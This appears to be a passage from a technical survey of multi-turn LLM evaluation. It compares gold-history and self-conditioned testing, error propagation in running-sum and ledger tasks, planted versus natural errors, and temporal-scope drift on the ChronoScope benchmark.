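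The no-history scores can be used to estimate how much of the gold-self gap is harm from the model's own replies and how much is benefit from gold ones. Qwen's gap is 14 points, all of it harm from its own replies, because gold history doesn't raise its score above the no-history score. Mixtral's gap is 4 points, but its own replies raise its score 3 points above the no-history score, so the gap comes from gold replies being better examples. These estimates are approximate because the histories in the two runs contained different documents. The harm to Qwen is a net figure, since its correct replies may have helped while its wrong ones hurt.

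History can also supply reasoning. For the follow-up questions, Kwan and colleagues condensed each conversation into one self-contained question. All 11 models in the full benchmark scored lower on these than in the conversation itself. In one example, the model must say how many brothers David has if each of his three sisters has one brother, and then if each has two. Without the conversation, a small Qwen model multiplied sisters by brothers and answered three and six. With a history that had already worked through the puzzle, it correctly answered none for the first case. For the second, it found one other brother but then wrongly gave the total as two.

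### Scores that rise from turn to turn

If correct replies teach the task, scores under gold history should rise as examples accumulate. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MT-Bench-101*, found this rise in three of their 13 tasks. In one, the user describes a job, such as turning sentences into polite requests, and then supplies the sentences one at a time. Bai and colleagues called the rise an "illusory improvement" because the models were picking up the style and pattern of the gold replies. When they ran two of these tasks again with a small model, ChatGLM3-6B, its scores rose over the turns with gold history and fell when the history contained its own replies.

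Bai and colleagues kept gold history anyway, because a model's own replies made the conversations less coherent. To limit the problem, they gave each conversation the score of its worst turn. A model that scores 4, 7 and 9 gets 4, so it gains nothing by improving after it has seen some good replies. The method doesn't help when the worst turn comes late, because the earlier good replies may have raised that score too. With this scoring, the automatic grades had 87% agreement with human judgement, compared with 75% when the researchers averaged the turns.

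Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MULTIVERSE*, tested 18 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 647 conversations of about four turns. They also made gold history the default, for the sake of a fair comparison, but warned that differences in style between a model and the gold replies could bias the results. GPT-4o wrote the conversations, and its instructions were to make each question harder than the one before. Many scores rose all the same. On a scale from 0 to 100, with gold history:

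| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.05 | 46.19 | 47.95 |
| GPT-4o | 48.56 | 49.12 | 49.63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.60 | 45.00 | 46.76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.13 | 50.58 | 48.15 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision | 14.38 | 26.63 | 21.61 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9.10 | 31.81 | 24.12 |

The models' ranking changes between turn 1, which has no history, and turn 4. The larger Qwen model drops from first place to fourth, the smaller one rises from fourth to first, and LLaVA-1.5, the weakest model at turn 1, overtakes LLaMA-3.2-11B. The gap between the best and worst of the 18 models shrinks from 43 points to 24.5. Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to models learning from the gold replies, though some of the change could come from later questions happening to suit weaker models.

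Models did much worse overall with their own replies in the history. The smaller Qwen model lost 30.44% and the larger one 44.64%, the biggest drop of any model. These must be percentages of the score with gold history, because a loss of 44.64 points would leave the larger model with an average of about 3, and the first turn alone contributes 13. If so, the larger model averages about 26.5 with its own history and the smaller one about 33.5, though they scored almost the same with gold history. Lee and colleagues report that these two losses were notably larger than other models'. The larger Qwen model therefore falls from third with gold history to seventh at best with its own.

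Error propagation does not easily explain this, because the model that lost most was also the best at turn 1 and should have had the fewest early mistakes to pass on. Lee and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models write differently from GPT-4o. That difference could matter because GPT-4o both wrote the gold replies and graded the models' replies against its own reference answers. A model that sees GPT-4o's replies can move towards the style of the reference answers, while one that sees only its own replies has no example of that style to follow. When a model sees its own replies, follow-up questions may also no longer fit the conversation, as on QuAC, which could lower its scores. Rewriting the gold replies in another model's style would help to separate these causes.

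### The same problem inside a conversation

A correct history can also lower a score. On MT-Eval's expansion task, Mixtral scored 9.50 when the document and one request came in a single message, but only 7.47 in a conversation with gold history. All five models scored lower in the conversation. The gap between gold and self-generated history, at most 0.17, doesn't capture this drop because it occurs with both histories. Distance from the document is one likely reason. When Kwan and colleagues inserted six unrelated turns between the document and the requests in the refinement task, Qwen's score fell from 6.30 to 5.17. With the six turns before the document, it was 6.18.

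*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) examined this loss with 800 travel problems, such as finding the last train that arrives before sunset. Each problem came in two forms. In the isolated form, the model received the question and the data in one message. In the dialogue form, it played a travel assistant with search and booking tools, and the question came at the end of a conversation written from templates. Every model received the same history, which contained none of the model's own errors.

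Most of the eight models averaged between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated problems. All did substantially worse in the dialogue, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The two forms differ in several ways, so Kartáč and colleagues also changed them one part at a time. Their multi-turn version of the isolated problem makes these changes:

1. It adds the earlier user and assistant messages from the dialogue, without the tool calls.
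2. It moves the original prompt, with the data, into the system message, which holds a model's standing instructions.
3. It puts the question in the last user message, and the system message now just tells the model to answer the user's questions from the data.

Scores fell significantly even though the model still had no tools and no instruction to act as a travel assistant. On the sunset problem, the small model Qwen3 4B went from 0.95 to 0.34, not far above its 0.18 in the full dialogue. Merging all the user's requests in the dialogue into one message raised scores. Kartáč and colleagues conclude that the multi-turn form is the most prominent cause of the loss. Their first test doesn't fully isolate that cause, because it also moves the data and the question to different places in the prompt, but the merging test supports the same conclusion.

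Other parts of the dialogue also affect scores. Removing the tools often raised them, but not to the level of the isolated problems. Adding two sentences to the isolated problem to tell the model it was a friendly travel assistant lowered the scores of about half the models.

The replies suggest a reason for the loss. On isolated problems, models usually worked through the steps at length before answering. In the dialogue they wrote less, and several gave the answer first and justified it afterwards. Command A quoted a hotel bill of £780 and then listed rooms at £240 and £600, which add up to £840. Mistral Small said a restaurant was 1.5 miles from a hotel when the distance was about 600 metres.

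The assistant's earlier messages in these templates are short and chatty, as suits a hotel booking. They are correct, but they also show the model examples of answering without visible working, so the demonstration effect could account for part of the loss. Kartáč and colleagues didn't test this, but adding worked steps to the template replies could do so. An instruction to take more time over reasoning helped some models but didn't make their replies longer. Models that reason in a separate trace before replying might avoid the problem, but Kartáč and colleagues consider them too slow and costly for this kind of service.

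### Gold history as the default

Despite these effects, there are good reasons to make gold history the standard for benchmarks. Suppose one model misunderstands the user at turn 1 and another doesn't. If each continues from its own replies, their scores at turn 4 partly measure turn 1 again. With gold history, both models answer the same question after the same text, so the tester can attribute a difference in scores to the replies at turn 4 and counts each mistake once. The stored questions also still fit the conversation. *StructFlowBench* (2025), a test of following instructions over several turns, uses gold history for similar reasons, citing reliability, fairness and comparability.

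Using a fixed history also saves time and computation. All the histories exist in advance, so a tester can run every turn of every conversation at once, or repeat a single turn without the rest. The savings are greatest when only the last turn is scored. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses Chinese conversations of up to 76 turns. With a fixed history, a model writes one reply per conversation, but with its own history it may have to write up to 76 to get one score, and again for each repeated run.

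The practical advantages of gold history hold up well, but scores are less comparable across models than they look, because identical text doesn't help every model equally. On MULTIVERSE, gold history helped weak models far more than strong ones, which narrows the differences between models and makes them harder to tell apart. The model that wrote the gold replies also has an advantage, since it continues from text close to its own writing while other models have to adapt. Gold history had already ranked two QuAC systems in the wrong order, for reasons other than these.

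Scores at different turns are even less comparable. At turn 4, a model has three good replies in its context that it lacked at turn 1, so a rising score doesn't show that it handles long conversations well. Testers can reduce these problems with little extra work by reporting first-turn scores separately and checking whether the ranking of models stays the same when a different model writes the gold replies. They still need at least a sample of self-conditioned runs to measure how a model handles its own mistakes.

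Ye and colleagues choose the type of history according to the skill they are testing. They fix the earlier replies in two of their six kinds of task, where the model has to work out which object or earlier topic the user means. In the other four, each model continues from its own replies. In one of these, the user repeatedly revises a set of prices, then asks for the final version. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.8% on this kind of task, compared with 84.9% for GPT-5.5, partly because its earlier replies kept old prices in the conversation, a weakness that a fixed history would have hidden. Ye and colleagues also found that models lost track of revised values less often when the history contained only the user's messages. But including the assistant's replies helped when a model had to remember a fact that the user had mentioned once in passing, such as owning a cat.

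## A running sum with a controlled number of past errors

Kwan and colleagues' random labels filled the history with far more errors than a model would normally make. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, controlled the share of wrong replies in the history, from zero upward. They also chose a task so simple that a model can hardly fail for lack of knowledge or a plan.

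The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the user gives one word. The model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total that started at zero, and replies with only the new total. Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

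If a model gets every turn right with the same probability $p$, its chance of a run without mistakes drops to $s$ after

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

turns. At $p = 0.99$, the chance is still one half after 69 turns, and at 0.995 after 138. This is the "illusion" in the paper's title, since a gain that looks tiny on a short test can double the length of task a model completes. Qwen3-32B's result corresponds to a $p$ of at most about 0.955, so it must have done worse on later turns than on its near-perfect first one.

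Models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, so neither skill was the problem on its own. Accuracy fell slowly when they received the numbers directly and kept a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up each number.

### New mistakes and inherited ones

The run below uses words and values from the paper's sample prompt, with an invented slip at turn 2.

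| Turn | Word and value | True total | Model's total | Marked against the true total | Marked against the model's previous total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm, 88 | 88 | 88 | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | coach, −31 | 57 | 67 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | could, 25 | 82 | 92 | Wrong | Correct |
| 4 | fault, −19 | 63 | 73 | Wrong | Correct |

After the slip, the model adds 25 and subtracts 19 correctly, but its total stays 10 too high. It gets one of the four turns right when scored against the true total, and three when scored only on whether it changed its own previous total by the right amount.

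Let $S_t$ be the true total, $\hat S_t$ the model's total, and $d_t = \hat S_t - S_t$ the difference between them. The two ways of marking a turn correct are

$$\text{true total:}\quad d_t = 0, \qquad\qquad \text{latest update:}\quad d_t = d_{t-1}.$$

$d_t$ changes when the model makes a new error and stays at the same non-zero value when the model only inherits an old one. Marking against the true total would give the same result at turns 3 and 4 whether the model made new errors there or only inherited an earlier one, so it can't be used to test whether early mistakes make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues therefore mark the latest update. They call the result turn accuracy, but "update accuracy" avoids confusion with scores against stored reference answers.

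This means a new reference answer for each history, like the 280 that the hotel conversation needed, but here a program can compute it automatically. However, it penalises recovery. If the model had corrected its earlier error and replied 63 at turn 4, it would lose the mark, because the expected answer is 92 minus 19, which is 73.

In other tasks, telling the two kinds of error apart takes more work. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had a model compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. When a run failed, they put its first error into a correct MD5 program and computed the fingerprint that this error alone would produce. Data analysis has no such program, so *LongDS-Bench* (2026) used an AI system to label the failures, and people checked a sample. One label, "cascade error",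 covers turns that are correct in themselves but build on a wrong earlier result. Errors specific to long conversations made up from 52% (for GPT-5.4) to 69% of failures, and cascade errors were the largest group among them.

Without such a separation, a falling score is hard to interpret. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had models track budgets, stock and similar quantities over 100 turns of constant difficulty. Accuracy for models that saw the whole conversation fell from about 60% at the start to about 10% by turn 20. Each answer was scored against the true value, so a single early error could account for many of the later failures. Replacing the history with a verified summary of the current quantities raised accuracy by 52 to 59 percentage points. But the summary simultaneously shortens the context, removes the model's earlier replies and supplies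 the correct state, so Şenol treats the result as a test of a remedy rather than of a cause.

### Writing the history by hand

In the running-sum task, update accuracy fell as the conversation went on. Perhaps the growing length of the text was to blame, or perhaps the model's past mistakes were making new ones more likely. In an ordinary run, both increase together. Sinha and colleagues separated them in three steps:

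1. They filled the earlier turns with correct totals, as in a gold-context test, and measured update accuracy at turn 100.
2. They made a chosen share of the earlier totals wrong, kept the format the same, and measured turn 100 again.
3. They repeated this with larger shares of wrong totals.

Write $A_t(r)$ for update accuracy at turn $t$ when a share $r$ of the earlier totals is wrong. The loss since the first turn then splits in two:

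$$A_1 - A_{100}(r) = \underbrace{A_1 - A_{100}(0)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{A_{100}(0) - A_{100}(r)}_{\text{self-conditioning effect}}$$

With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues named this further fall the self-conditioning effect. The term refers to a finding about models, while self-conditioned evaluation is a way of testing them. The effect resembles exposure bias, but with whole replies instead of single words.

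Model size affected the two parts differently. Larger models lost less accuracy as the conversation grew longer. Three very large models that answer without thinking first, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell steadily as errors were added to it. A gold-context test would have shown almost no problem with these models, even after 100 turns.

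Sinha and colleagues write in one caption that larger models self-condition more, but in the main text they claim only that size doesn't help. The weaker claim is safer, because accuracy can fall further when it starts near 100%. They suggest that the effect has the same source as learning from examples in the prompt, with the wrong totals acting as bad examples. A language model tends to produce the likeliest continuation of its context, and after many wrong totals that may be another wrong total.

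An error at turn 30 can't make the sum at turn 100 any harder, because the update needs only the previous total and one number. These models also probably weren't being marked wrong for returning to the true total. That would have required adding up 100 numbers at once, and DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six without written working.

The effect of length is harder to isolate. At turn 1 the model adds a number to zero, which is only a look-up, but by turn 100 the total usually has three digits, so some of the loss could come from harder sums. The 99 correct totals before turn 100 also serve as worked examples, which could hide some of the harm from length. Neither problem affects the comparison between error rates much, because both measurements come from turn 100. Each wrong total replaces a good example, but at moderate error rates dozens of good ones remain.

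Gemma3 12B performed well for more turns when it could see only the most recent ones, and it did better the fewer it saw. This works because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, which is rarely true of a real conversation. Shortening the history also reduces the number of past errors the model sees, so the result doesn't show whether the length or the errors hurt performance.

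Asking models to check themselves worked less well. At each turn, Sinha and colleagues told the model to verify its previous total and recompute the whole sum if necessary. Gemma3 models that wrote out their working improved in the early turns, but the checks used up their context window (the amount of text a model can take in), and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.

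### Models that think before answering

When Qwen3 models wrote a long reasoning trace before replying, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level whatever the share of past errors, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. These models learned to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, so they may be less inclined to continue a pattern of mistakes. Alternatively, the chat format removes the reasoning traces of earlier turns, which could protect the models by making them work out each new turn afresh.

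In support of the second explanation, they report that the traces don't refer back to earlier answers. That is hard to reconcile with marking the latest update. A model that ignored its previous total would have to add up all 100 numbers, and if that previous total was wrong, the correct sum would be marked as a wrong update. Either the models used the last total and ignored only the older ones, or the answers in these runs were marked against the true total.

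Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step didn't prevent the effect when Sinha and colleagues gave them a history of computer-generated reasoning that contained errors. This result fits either explanation, because these models lacked the Qwen3 training and also had the faulty reasoning in their context. The reasoning had to stay in the history because the models stopped writing out their own when it was removed.

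Discarding old reasoning can also hurt performance. On Pai and Xian's main provider, 34 runs of their MD5 task with gpt-oss-120b produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those fingerprints were correct. (Another 71 runs, including some abandoned during development, never produced one.) These runs kept the model's earlier reasoning in its context, and success collapsed when Pai and Xian removed it. Moving the same text into the visible replies didn't help either. A running total is easier in this respect, because each reply contains everything the next turn needs.

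A counterexample from 2026 shows that thinking doesn't protect models from every kind of past error. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed attempts at a problem, told them to check each attempt, and asked for a new solution. These are the results in percent for five of the models on 13 harder problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition:

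| Model | No attempt shown | One failed attempt | Two failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The strongest models lost a few points, which is weak evidence with only 13 problems, but the open-weight models lost a lot. The extra text is unlikely to be the cause, since correct attempts generally raised scores. Telling the models explicitly that the attempt was wrong didn't restore their accuracy on most tests. In a puzzle that asks for an expression that uses four given numbers and equals 24, their new solutions were also closer in structure to the failed attempt than solutions they wrote without seeing it.

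Wrong totals in a running sum thus do not mislead Qwen3 with thinking, but wrong attempts at a mathematics problem do. This is probably because an old total is of no use for the next addition, whereas a failed attempt at the same problem contains a method that the model may adopt. If visible faulty reasoning is what misleads the model, that would favour Sinha and colleagues' second explanation, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to settle it.

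Extra text can weaken reasoning even without planted errors. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) took reasoning that models had written for olympiad problems with long additional input in context, and appended an instruction to check everything again. Accuracy improved whether or not the long input was still there, but the models checked for longer and reached better answers when it was removed. Long context seems to make reasoning models less thorough, which may be how length still affects them.

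### Inserted text that breaks a counter

A single score per turn can also hide which part of a task has failed. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time, and kept the model's own replies in the history. Each record holds a short code, two integers and a random string. The model must reply with the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the integers and a copy of the string. If the code has appeared before, the model must instead mark the record as a duplicate. Serval scored the counter, the processing of the current record and the recognition of duplicates separately.

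With nothing added, the counter made no error in 8,000 steps. Serval then inserted a block of text before each message. On one of the two machines used, the results were:

| Inserted text | Runs with a counter error | Wrong code or sum, per applicable step | Chance per step of a first duplicate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 0.77% | 0.39% |
| Irrelevant text | 20 of 20 | 0.58% | 0.48% |
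| List of codes already seen | 20 of 20 | 0.57% | 0.19% |
| The rules again | 6 of 8 | 0.69% | 14% |

Irrelevant text broke the counter in every run and had little or no effect on the sums. On the other machine, the uncertainty allows for an increase of up to about 60% in code and sum errors, which is still far less than the damage to the counter. The list of codes contains useful information and roughly halved the rate of first duplicate errors, so a tester who looked only at duplicates would have recommended it. But it broke the counter even sooner than the irrelevant text did, at a median of step 18 compared with step 114.

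Under the irrelevant text, 63% of all counter values were wrong, although the chance of a first counter error was only 0.71% per step. If that chance were constant and no run ever recovered, about 67% of the values would be wrong. Errors carried over from earlier steps could therefore account for nearly all of the wrong values.

Serval also planted a single error by making the counter in the model's latest reply 10 too high at about step 100. All 20 runs were still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later, so the model had kept counting correctly from the wrong number. The planted error therefore did not make new errors more likely, at least for a task as easy as adding one. When a reminder of the true count was added before each message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

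The reminder also prevented failures when the irrelevant text came before every message. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. Neutral filler of the same length didn't help (19 of 20 runs failed). A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of 15 runs, four recovered for the rest of the test, four recovered but failed again later, and five never recovered.

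Duplicate recognition got worse as the runs went on, even without inserted text. On one machine, the chance of a first error rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The rise persisted when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, though that count included only eight errors. Part of the rise comes from harder questions later in the run rather than from length itself. A code can repeat from 150 or 300 steps back only once the ledger is that long, and the model missed many of these distant repeats. The model missed repeats from 5 or 40 steps back no more often late in the run than early on.

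### How real errors differ from planted ones

Sinha and colleagues' planted errors are wrong numbers in the same format as a correct reply. The models' real errors sometimes broke that format. Qwen3-8B, which had to answer without showing its working, often wrote the whole calculation in the answer field, as in "39 + 51 = 90", and was marked wrong. Unlike bare wrong totals, such replies in the history could lead the model to make more format errors, but they could also lead it to work through the calculation.

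Real errors also tend to fall on difficult items. This matters little for a running sum, where most turns are about equally hard. In other tasks, errors planted at random will mostly land on items that the model would have got right. Errors on those items probably do less damage, judging by *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. Cheng and colleagues came closer to natural conditions by using failed attempts that models had actually produced, on problems that those models sometimes solved.

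Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, show that models trained to correct planted errors can still miss most natural ones. They trained small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on worked solutions with planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They then tested these models on new planted errors and on natural errors made by versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. On small Sudoku puzzles, the Qwen model recognised 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, the Gemma model recognised 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones.

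The wording of the errors can't explain the multiplication result, because Wu and colleagues' program for planting errors could reproduce at least 95% of the natural ones character for character. The planted and natural errors differed in where they occurred. A natural error falls at a step that the model is prone to get wrong in that particular calculation, so the model is likely to get it wrong again when it checks. When a model's output acknowledged a mistake but didn't fix it, it almost always repeated the same wrong step. Planted errors are easier to catch, so a test based on them could overestimate how well a model recovers from its own errors.

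Whether an error appears to be the model's own also matters. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often miss errors in their own output that they catch when the same errors come from outside. In one set of mathematics problems, external errors prompted 179.5% more words that signal a correction than the models' own errors did. Sinha and colleagues' design handles this well because it places the planted totals in the model's own replies.

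Natural runs give weaker evidence that past errors cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, because the agent repeated its mistakes or based its plans on earlier misjudgements. Without rerunning the agents on corrected histories, nobody can tell how many would have failed anyway.

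Correcting an agent's history is harder than correcting a running total, because an agent's mistakes also change things outside the conversation. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong venue. They then rewrote the history to show the correct value but left the wrong one in the plan. The agents that took over got 44% of the next entries right, compared with 50% when the history still showed the mistake. A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised the figure to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no information. For an agent, a history without visible errors is a fair gold context only if the tester also repairs what the errors changed.

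## Questions about a past year: failure with every earlier answer correct

When every earlier total in the history was correct, the strongest models kept up the running sum almost perfectly for 100 turns. A correct history helped much less with questions about past years. Atri and colleagues tested nine models on such questions, and even the best, GPT-4, got only 44% of the follow-ups right when all the earlier replies were correct. They conclude that even oracle supervision (a history of reference answers) does not guarantee that a model stays coherent about time. The models may have scored low because they lost track of the year, or because they never knew the answers.

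### The period a question is about

Suppose a user asks who was prime minister of the United Kingdom in 2012, and then asks who the deputy prime minister was. The second question has no date, but most people would take it to be about 2012 and answer Nick Clegg. Atri and colleagues use the term "temporal scope" for the period a question is about. The scope normally carries over to the next question, even if the user asks about a different person or place, and changes when the user names another year.

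A model that names the current deputy has drifted to the present. The drift measure uses only those turns for which Wikidata, a public database of facts, has a 2025 answer that differs from the answer at the time. If $D$ is the set of these turns, $\hat y_t$ the model's answer and $y_t^{\text{pres}}$ the 2025 answer, then

$$\text{Drift} = \frac{\text{number of turns in } D \text{ with } \hat y_t = y_t^{\text{pres}}}{\text{number of turns in } D}$$

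A drift of 0.16 means that the model gave today's answer on 16% of the turns where today's answer is wrong.

Many turns fall outside $D$ because the fact hasn't changed, and a model that ignores the year can still get those right. Accuracy over all turns is therefore a poor measure of whether a model keeps the scope. Accuracy on $D$ alone would be a better measure, but Atri and colleagues don't report it.

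The 2025 answer also does not always match what a model treats as current. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates wrong answers that were true when a model's training data ended from wrong answers that were already out of date by then. Suppose a model whose training data ended in 2022 is asked who held an office in 2012, and it names the 2022 office-holder. If somebody else held the office in 2025, the drift measure counts the answer as an ordinary mistake rather than as drift.

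### Building conversations from a database

The benchmark, ChronoScope, contains 1,469,628 chains of questions, and a program generated all of them from Wikidata. The construction has four steps:

1. Take copies of Wikidata from 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and choose a set of dates, by default four per year.
2. For each date, collect the facts that were valid then. A fact with a start date and no end date counts as still valid.
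3. For each subject and property, such as a person and their employer, keep only one value.
4. Turn the facts into questions with fixed templates. The first question in a chain states the year, and later ones may leave it out.

The chains have between 2 and 11 turns and belong to 11 families. Four of these families have only two turns, and they make up 85% of the benchmark:

| Family | Chains | First question and answer | Follow-up | Reference answer |
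|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carryover | 552,408 | Which organization did Jaakko Astola work for in 2022? (Research Council of Finland) | Which organization was it a member of? | Academia Europaea |
| Carryover-then | 324,637 | In 2022, which country was Ishimsky District in? (Russia) | Where was it located administratively at the time? | Tyumen Oblast |
| Scope switch | 233,098 | Where did Sang-Hun Jeong work in 2014? (Gangneung-Wonju National University College of Dentistry) | What about in 2005: who employed them? | Korea Basic Science Institute |
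| Cross-entity | 144,618 | In 2022, what type of thing was Jelemek? (Cadastral area in the Czech Republic) | And for Neuforweiler, how would you categorize it at the time? | Neighborhood |

The longer families include temporal narratives, in which the questions cover the same fact in a series of years. In others, the question is whether something stayed true throughout a period, or how many different values it took.

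In the questions-only run of the Ishimsky District chain, a model has to say where "it" was located without being given the district's name or the year. A low score on this run therefore doesn't show that the missing year caused the errors.

The system prompt instructs the model to use the conversation, give only the answer, and keep to any time period that an earlier turn establishes unless the conversation explicitly changes it. The model therefore doesn't have to guess whether the user still means the same year. A natural conversation lacks that instruction, so the test is easier in that respect.

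### Three histories, nine models

Atri and colleagues report these scores, here for six of the nine models. Each cell gives gold context, self-conditioned and questions-only, in that order.

| Model | Turn accuracy | Strict chain accuracy | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.441 / 0.294 / 0.192 | 0.061 / 0.015 / 0.012 | 0.163 / 0.215 / 0.292 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.384 / 0.225 / 0.141 | 0.045 / 0.013 / 0.008 | 0.197 / 0.254 / 0.328 |
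| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.323 / 0.188 / 0.114 | 0.032 / 0.008 / 0.006 | 0.226 / 0.284 / 0.346 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.306 / 0.188 / 0.125 | 0.089 / 0.002 / 0.017 | 0.042 / 0.007 / 0.012 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.277 / 0.184 / 0.093 | 0.074 / 0.002 / 0.010 | 0.084 / 0.010 / 0.030 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.247 / 0.204 / 0.040 | 0.066 / 0.001 / 0.005 | 0.081 / 0.008 / 0.019 |

Turn accuracy is highest with gold context and lowest with no history for all nine models. But it is below 50% for every model even with gold context, and every model completes fewer than 10% of chains.

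The argument for blaming scope starts from the gold context, in which the first question states the year, the reply to it is correct, and the system prompt tells the model to stay in that period. If the model lacked the facts, we would expect its wrong answers to be scattered. Some of them are instead true statements about the present, as if the model had identified the right person and relation but looked up the wrong year. GPT-4 gave such answers on 16% of the eligible turns. GPT-4 and Gemini have the highest turn accuracy but also drift much more than the open-weight models. Atri and colleagues take this as a sign that firm knowledge of the present is hard to override.

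They also tested whether the templates' stiff wording caused the failures. They had GPT-5 rephrase the questions in 10,000 chains, keeping the same subjects, years and answers, and accuracy hardly changed. Under gold context, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.250 with both wordings, and its drift rose slightly, from 0.086 to 0.113. They interpret this to mean that a correct history gives the model facts about a period but does not make it apply that period to the next question.

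On two-turn chains, GPT-4 scored 0.518 with the reference reply in its history and 0.352 with its own. The two histories differ only in that short reply. Both contain the user's question, which includes the year, so a missing year can't explain the gold-self gap. A wrong first answer may have misled the model. The reference reply may also have acted as a worked example, since few people would guess that the expected description of Jelemek is "cadastral area in the Czech Republic". After seeing one such label, a model can better predict the expected description of Neuforweiler.

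### Today's answer as the only one a model knows

A model that gives today's answer knows that answer, but it may not know the answer for 2005. If a model has learned only one employer for a person, it will probably name that employer whatever year the user has in mind, and this counts as drift even if the model understood the question. Atri and colleagues say that the errors occur despite correct underlying knowledge, but they measure only knowledge of the present.

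Other tests suggest that models often lack knowledge of the past. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines, naming the year of the guideline in the question. The models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on superseded guidelines as on current ones. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists of facts, every model did worse on questions that specified a range of years than on questions about facts that never change. The questions in both tests stated the period, so the models could not fail by losing track of an implied one. ChronoScope also asks about people and places far more obscure than a prime minister, and a model with 7 billion parameters has probably never learned where Sang-Hun Jeong worked in 2005.

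For some chains, a model can't have learned the answer. Many of the published examples are about 2022, and OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of ChatGPT-3.5's training data. If a fact changed between those dates, a closer focus on the period in the question would not have helped.

Atri and colleagues state that models do well when the user repeats the period, but none of their three conditions repeats it in every follow-up. Their results by family come closest to a test. These are for Qwen-2.5-7B under gold context:

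| Family | Turns that leave out the year | Turn accuracy | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval reasoning | 4% | 0.675 | 0.005 |
| Distinct count | 4% | 0.486 | 0.004 |
| Carryover | 51% | 0.409 | 0.078 |
| Interval change | 23% | 0.379 | 0.006 |
| Temporal narrative | 3% | 0.172 | 0.075 |
| Scope switch | 6% | 0.027 | 0.187 |

Carryover chains have two turns and the first states the year, so if 51% of turns state it, practically every follow-up leaves it out. In scope-switch chains, nearly every follow-up states the year, yet Qwen got only 2.7% of those questions right, compared with 40.9% of the carryover questions, and gave today's answer more than twice as often. Temporal narratives also state the year almost every time, and Qwen got only 17% of those right. This suggests that forgetting an unstated year is not the main problem.

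The comparison is confounded because the question families ask about different kinds of facts. Scope-switch and narrative questions often concern values that have changed, whereas a carryover question may concern one that hasn't, such as which region a district belongs to. This difference itself favours missing knowledge as an explanation, because a changed fact requires the model to have learned more than one value.

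A failed scope switch can still be a scope failure in Atri and colleagues' sense, because their definition includes moving to a new year when the user names one. The model may have stuck to the first year and repeated the reply already in the history, which would mean it relied too heavily on the earlier turn rather than forgetting it. The drift measure doesn't separate over-reliance from forgetting, because repeating an earlier answer that was still true in 2025 also counts as drift. Counting the existing replies in which Qwen repeated the previous answer would show how common this was.

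A simpler explanation for the high scores on interval and counting questions is that a model can answer them from the history without recalling any fact. Judging by their length and number of year changes, the chains containing these questions ask for a value in several years and then ask about the whole period. Under gold context, the history contains all the earlier values, so the model can count them. Questions about whether something stayed true are also easy to guess.

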